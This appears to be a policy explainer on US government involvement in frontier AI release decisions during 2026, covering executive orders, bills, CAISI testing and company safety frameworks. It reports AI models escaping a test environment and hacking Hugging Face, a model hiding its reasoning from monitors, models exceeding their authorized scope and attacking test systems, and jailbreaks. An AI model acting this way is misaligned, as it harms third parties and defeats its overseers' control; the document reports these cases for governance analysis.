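# How far governments can intervene in AI developers' release decisions

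## Who decides whether an AI model is released

In the United States, the company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model decides who else may use it. A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and with what restrictions to make a model available, or whether to withdraw it. Federal law does not require a developer to ask permission first. In 2026, however, federal officials intervened in several release decisions, all about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Their main concern was cybersecurity, because a model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software can also help attackers find them.

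### Forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers produced by its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. Control over release is therefore mostly control over the weights, though other parts matter too. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) break the openness of an AI system down into compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a user's request). A company can open one of these and keep another closed.

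The most restrictive choice is to keep a model for the company's own staff, but this does not contain every risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other, unreleased models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased models.

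A developer can also limit access to a few vetted partners. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report that relays the American broadcaster CNBC, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited number of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did much the same with its Daybreak programme. If the developer plans to widen access later, this is the first step of a staged release.

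A paid service over the internet reaches far more people. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (a channel for requests from other software). The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the developer can still intervene in many ways after release. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a House bill of July 2026 would require large developers to preserve the ability to refuse new requests, restrict or end a user's access, block suspicious accounts, reduce computing power, switch off individual capabilities, and shut the model down.

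A developer that publishes a model's weights for download gives up that control. Users run the model on their own machines and can change the weights, as Lawfare notes of Meta's Llama models. They can also remove the safeguards with further training.

These forms of release differ in how far a developer can undo them. A developer can cut off a hosted model or a partner programme within hours. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users on the evening of a Commerce Department order. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Some effects of a release remain after access is cut off. An attacker who has already found a software flaw with the model's help, for example, still knows about the flaw. A developer that withdraws downloadable weights can take down only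 its own copy. Copies on other people's disks keep working, so a check on such a model can be fully effective only if it takes place before release.

### The parties to a dispute

The developer knows most about an unreleased model because it has the training data, its own test results and records of how the model behaved in internal use. It also writes its own safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

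Outside researchers and watchdogs can examine an unreleased model only under conditions the developer sets. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. Even access to the finished model may not be enough. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked whether the final booking was correct, but a tester who does not see every step can miss a serious mistake.

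Everyone else with a complaint normally has to wait for release. That includes critics without an agreement, as well as rivals and most customers, unless the developer has picked them as early partners. A delay may help rivals and hurt customers, but both groups can also find problems the developer missed. The June order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which also sells AI services, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely.

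Officials depend largely on what companies agree to show them. The main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that looks for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

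CAISI's position is still weak. FedScoop notes in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that Congress has never formally authorized it, and it has no power to restrict a model. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found in November that it had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, companies that give the center access voluntarily have a reason to tell it less if what they disclose can lead to an order against them.

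### What a government can do

A government can stop or delay a release. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest American case, although it was an export control and came after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

A government can also let a release go ahead and shape its terms. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, CNN, 2026). OpenAI agreed. Its public statement, quoted in The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), described a short-term step and said that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation. In a memo to staff, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". A White House official later told CNBC that the government neither approves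 nor rejects releases, that all cooperation is voluntary, and that companies still decide on timing and scope. These accounts come from the parties involved, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a company that agrees to a request has formally made the decision itself, however free it was to refuse.

Governments can also press developers to loosen restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. This procurement measure shuts a supplier out of defence contracts on security grounds. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Three months after the designation, the government issued its order on Fable 5, this time treating Anthropic's safeguards as too easy to get round rather than too strict.

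Officials can also leave the release decision to the company. In late September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary and did not change who decides whether a model is released.

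### Four legal forms

A government that does not want to rely on requests and developers' promises can use several kinds of law to give itself a role in release decisions. These laws differ mainly in what happens if the authorities do nothing.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it, so the developer cannot go ahead if the authority does not respond. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would allow developers to deploy a model only if they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would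 face steep daily fines. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared an idea then under discussion in the White House to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new products.

Notification is less demanding. The developer tells an authority what it is about to release, perhaps waits for a fixed period, and may then go ahead without approval unless someone finds legal grounds to stop it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a similar voluntary scheme that gives agencies up to 30 days to examine a model.

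A disclosure duty requires developers to inform the public or a regulator, but gives neither a say over the release. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would require large developers to publish which risks they had assessed before releasing a model, what they found and what they did about it. Independent auditors would check developers' compliance with their own safety plans every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois has passed a law of this type, S.B. 315, which Mondaq's monthly round-up *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

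Liability leaves a developer free to release a model but makes it answer for any harm afterwards, usually in court. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful, though that reason is weaker where the damage could exceed everything the company owns. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions. The same draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, and bills often combine forms of intervention in this way.

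### The default rule in the United States

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Executive Order 14409 stops short of formal licensing or required preclearance, and leaves it to Congress to decide whether testing before release should become mandatory. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

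An official who wants to stop a release must therefore rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, which in June was export-control law. The Atlantic Council's analysis calls this a poor fit because such controls normally target defined end-uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas the order cut off a whole class of users from a running service. Adam Conner thinks practice has moved away from the formal rule. The title of his article (Conner 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*) calls the still unpublished framework under the June order a "de facto" licensing system. This is a critic's description of how the scheme works, and no statute establishes such a system.

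Several proposals would give the government the authority it lacks. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a defined incident, for example if the model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials would normally begin by limiting access or single capabilities. Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher threshold. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model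 on its own.

There is no sign that any of these had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven Great American AI Act bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the package's safety rules for the largest models, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. On 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that one of the bill's two authors was still reworking it, possibly without the other's support. They also listed a business group's call for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the government did not yet have that authority. The default rule still held as the year ended, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities was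 due in January.

### Chronology, April to December 2026

- April: CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, loses the post after four days.
- Early May: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test models before release.
- 21 May: Trump does not sign a draft order on pre-release access that observers expected that day.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 4 June: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish the draft Great American AI Act.
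- 12 June: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone.
- 26 June: OpenAI announces a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores global access to Fable 5.
- July: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 23 July: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
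- August: The administration completes its voluntary review framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- 14 September: Stan reports on the Senate draft with a power to block models.
- Late September: Six technology companies sign the White House accord.
- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
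- 12 October: News breaks of a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays.
- October: Politico reveals Anthropic's draft bill.
- 3 November: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 3 December: Officials and the accord's signatories set target dates for audits and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

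## How companies make release decisions on their own

Without a statute on release, the developer's own safety framework is usually the nearest thing to a rule. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists features that many of them share, such as evaluation timetables, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but still used the second version's thresholds to judge its GPT-6 Astra model in September.

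### From threshold to system card

Both companies first decide which abilities would be dangerous enough to call for special measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). An ability qualifies only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

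OpenAI's staff then evaluate the model. They begin with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, and a model that achieves it may have reached a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the staff test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the results in a Capabilities Report. It then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside experts.

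If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's next step is a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, what protects against each route to it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. Staff consider both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. Against malicious users, they might rely on refusals that resist jailbreaks, on monitoring, or on giving access only to people they trust. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet that standard. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions.

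After a major release decision, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasoning, though it may redact them to protect trade secrets or safety. Developers usually publish this information in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also starts from thresholds, but contains fewer fixed requirements. The four thresholds concern help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, AI systems that could commit sabotage from a position of trust, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic states both its own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, in which it estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits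 justify it. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

### Who can say no

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. The advisory group does not necessarily take part, since OpenAI writes only that the group "may" review these determinations.

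At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of it afterwards. But they must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. This gives them a veto when competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement.

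The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers can publish their criticism but cannot stop a release. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, but management decides whether to release the model.

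### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not offer it for general sale because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing. Partners such as Amazon Web Services would use the model to strengthen their code. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it did not sell.

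Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to eventually offer models of this class widely. To do so, it needed safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them first on a less risky model. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, quoted Anthropic's statement of these plans on his blog. He thought the security risks were credible and the delay was "a reasonable trade-off".

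Anthropic seems to have made this decision at its own discretion. The July version of its policy has no threshold for hacking, and the change log lists no removal of one since the February rewrite. An outsider could not have pointed to a clause that required the company to hold the model back, and no clause set how far access should widen later. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, and the White House objected to wider access. Anthropic also released the successors Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations.

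### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra followed its written framework more closely. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed a model at that level. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

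OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added further filters, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task automatically. It then judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

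OpenAI staged its 3 September release of GPT-6 Astra by customer and by function. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions. Other users could have Astra review code for security flaws but not write exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It followed a similar pattern on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a few vetted customers received it first, and OpenAI planned to extend access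 to all approved members of its Daybreak Red tier within weeks.

The framework slowed Astra down, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. One of those safeguards is monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but Android Central reported that Astra could hide its reasoning from the monitors.

OpenAI did not give GPT-6.1 Astra even a restricted release. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI gave Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

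Vetting customers would have done little to solve this problem, because it protects against users with bad intentions, and a model can overstep its instructions even when working for a trustworthy customer. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its instructions. In a test with hidden traps, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. That result evidently did not carry over to the next model.

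### The dropped pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, contained a firmer commitment than the current one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rule was still in force in 2025. Under that year's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards at once, it could take interim measures instead.

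On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite without the general pledge. The company mainly argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

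Two narrower promises to delay remain, both for models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such a model have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

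The company restricted Mythos Preview that same month, so its voluntary restraint continued after the pledge ended. Without the pledge, however, it is harder for outsiders to say when the company should restrict a release and to hold it accountable if it doesn't.

OpenAI had adopted an escape clause of its own in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Goldman and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model because a rival had already done so.

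### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests for the test. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents running on these models had taken part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public. OpenAI did not disclose until the following week that its own models had been responsible. It later said that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident, which may be true, but the agents were running without those safeguards. To measure the full danger of a model, testers must remove its refusals and rely on the test environment to contain it. The evaluation that OpenAI's framework requires before release therefore created a risk of its own.

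OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early findings on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also cut frontier training off from the live internet and now has its strongest models look for weak points in the test systems by trying to break out of them.

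OpenAI monitors all internal use in which a model can operate other software. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the added computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* questioned whether the emergency measures would become permanent requirements. By November, OpenAI was describing many of them as normal practice. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

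After OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a test, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported.

### Evidence on compliance

Companies themselves supply much of the evidence on whether they keep their promises. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a self-assessment, with no independent score, covering the commitments it had made at the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits. It said it remained committed to them and described its Preparedness Framework and its work with outside partners.

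Anthropic's public history of its policy contains some admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and reported four shortfalls:

- It had completed one round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced some test tasks without the policy update that one reading of an ambiguous clause required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
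- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified.

Anthropic concluded that all four breaches had posed minimal risk. In three cases it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy's text, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The admissions are useful, but Anthropic itself judged how serious the breaches were and then rewrote the rules. Its current policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures.

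A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is much harder for outsiders to check than a deadline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. Without a clear standard, even a well-informed critic would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### The case for and against self-governance

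The best argument for leaving release decisions to companies is that they know more and can act faster than governments. A developer can test a model during training and compare versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI published its warning about Astra the morning after its staff reached their conclusion, and it needed no legal finding to pause its work. Test methods also change quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. A public agency that had to write such tests into regulations would probably fall further behind.

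Voluntary frameworks can also become a basis for law. GovAI counts them among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies have also accepted commercial disadvantages under these frameworks. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down its releases, and Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview.

One serious objection to letting companies decide on their own is competition, because both companies state in their frameworks that rivals' conduct may lead them to do less. Another is that a developer chooses which dangers count and has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on the grounds that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Yet its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. The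 people who bear the risk may also have no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's choice of test.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers, rather than leaving developers to govern themselves. These third parties would decide which developers must submit risk analyses and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. To do this, they would need much of the access and expertise that developers now have.

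## Voluntary government review before release

Developers in the United States do not need government permission to release a model. In 2026, however, officials used testing agreements, requests and a review framework, all formally voluntary, to help choose which customers got some frontier models first.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's testing agreements are the oldest of these arrangements. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and presented the change as a turn away from regulation, but Tom's Hardware reports that its core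 work stayed largely the same.

When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the voluntary reviews in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five.

CAISI tests models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, but it cannot block a release. If its staff find something alarming, they can warn the developer, which decides what to do. Outsiders would struggle to check that decision, because the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests. However, the Action Plan tells regulators to explore how they could use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A company that submits a model for testing may therefore be supplying evidence to an agency that, unlike CAISI, can issue orders.

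CAISI also moved closer to the White House during the year. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days in April. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

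### The objection to wider access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had voluntarily restricted access to Mythos Preview. When it wanted to widen access in spring 2026, the White House reportedly refused to agree. No executive order on pre-release review existed yet, and Anthropic was not legally required to ask for approval.

The White House had an obvious security interest in Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Each additional partner could use it to repair such flaws, but also added to the risk that access could leak.

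Anthropic had its own reasons to take the objection seriously. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk shortly before the model came out. Officials had also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and an early draft would have made government vetting compulsory. Ignoring the White House then might have strengthened the case for compulsory vetting.

Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing by the time Trump signed the order in June, so the objection was not a lasting veto. It is also hard to tell how much the objection changed, because Anthropic never intended to put this model on general sale. Official pressure and the company's own caution both favored limiting access.

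### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

Observers expected Trump to sign an order on 21 May about government access to AI models before release. Technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block. Trump decided not to sign the draft, which would have given the government 90 days of access to a model before release. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. It reduced the period to 30 days.

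The shorter window matters to developers because they release new frontier models every few weeks or months. After a 90-day review, a model might no longer be at the frontier. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that the shorter review may not give testers enough time to identify some risks.

The White House presented the order as a limited measure. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. PBS News also quoted Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the order "a step in the right direction". He welcomed that it was voluntary but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen for review.

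### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put three departments in charge of the review scheme and gave them 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

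Clause 3(a) concerns which models the scheme covers. The agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Secrecy keeps developers from training models on the test questions, which avoids the problem OpenAI had with its first cyber test for GPT-6 Astra. But secrecy also means that a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its next model will fall under the scheme, and the section provides no appeal. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but had no special hacking ability would fall outside it, even though CAISI tests for both.

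Clause 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can find out from the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. Officials can therefore learn about a model well before the company announces it.

Under 3(b)(ii), the developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before release, but the public gets access only after those partners do. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last, so a model could remain unavailable to the public for much longer than 30 days.

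The order does not set a standard that a model must meet during those 30 days, or a consequence if it does badly. Once the period ends, a developer may formally proceed whatever the testers have found. In return for access, the government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participating companies may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

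Clause 3(b)(iii) comes closest to addressing the release decision. It lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, with the stated aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The clause contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for who prevails if the company and the government disagree. According to Tom's Hardware, Londoño told The Register that this kind of government involvement could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

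Officials might want to add partners to a developer's list. Section 2(c) of the order instructs agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials might, for example, want a small water company included when the developer would prefer to start with large paying customers.

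Clause 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the NSA cannot rely on that section to forbid a release. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also prevents companies from enforcing 3(c) against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part would need another legal ground to sue, such as the constitutional limits on coercive requests.

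A legal analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, predicted that participation might be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice". A company that refused could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. The release of GPT-5.6 soon provided a first test of this prediction.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The agencies were still working on the framework when OpenAI agreed to the White House's request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June and released the model publicly on 9 July. If Altman's memo to staff was accurate, the government approved access "customer by customer" between those dates.

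This procedure rested on a request, so OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval of each customer. If it did wait, however, a customer could not use the model until an approval arrived, just as under a licensing law.

OpenAI also knew that the government could do more than ask. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit group Protect Democracy. This does not prove that OpenAI gave in to a threat, since it may have shared the government's concern about the model or thought good relations were worth a thirteen-day delay. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government, but does so on "information and belief", the legal phrase for a claim that a plaintiff cannot yet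 prove.

### Officials and the choice of partners

In July, news reports claimed that officials would choose the companies that received early access to new models. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases.

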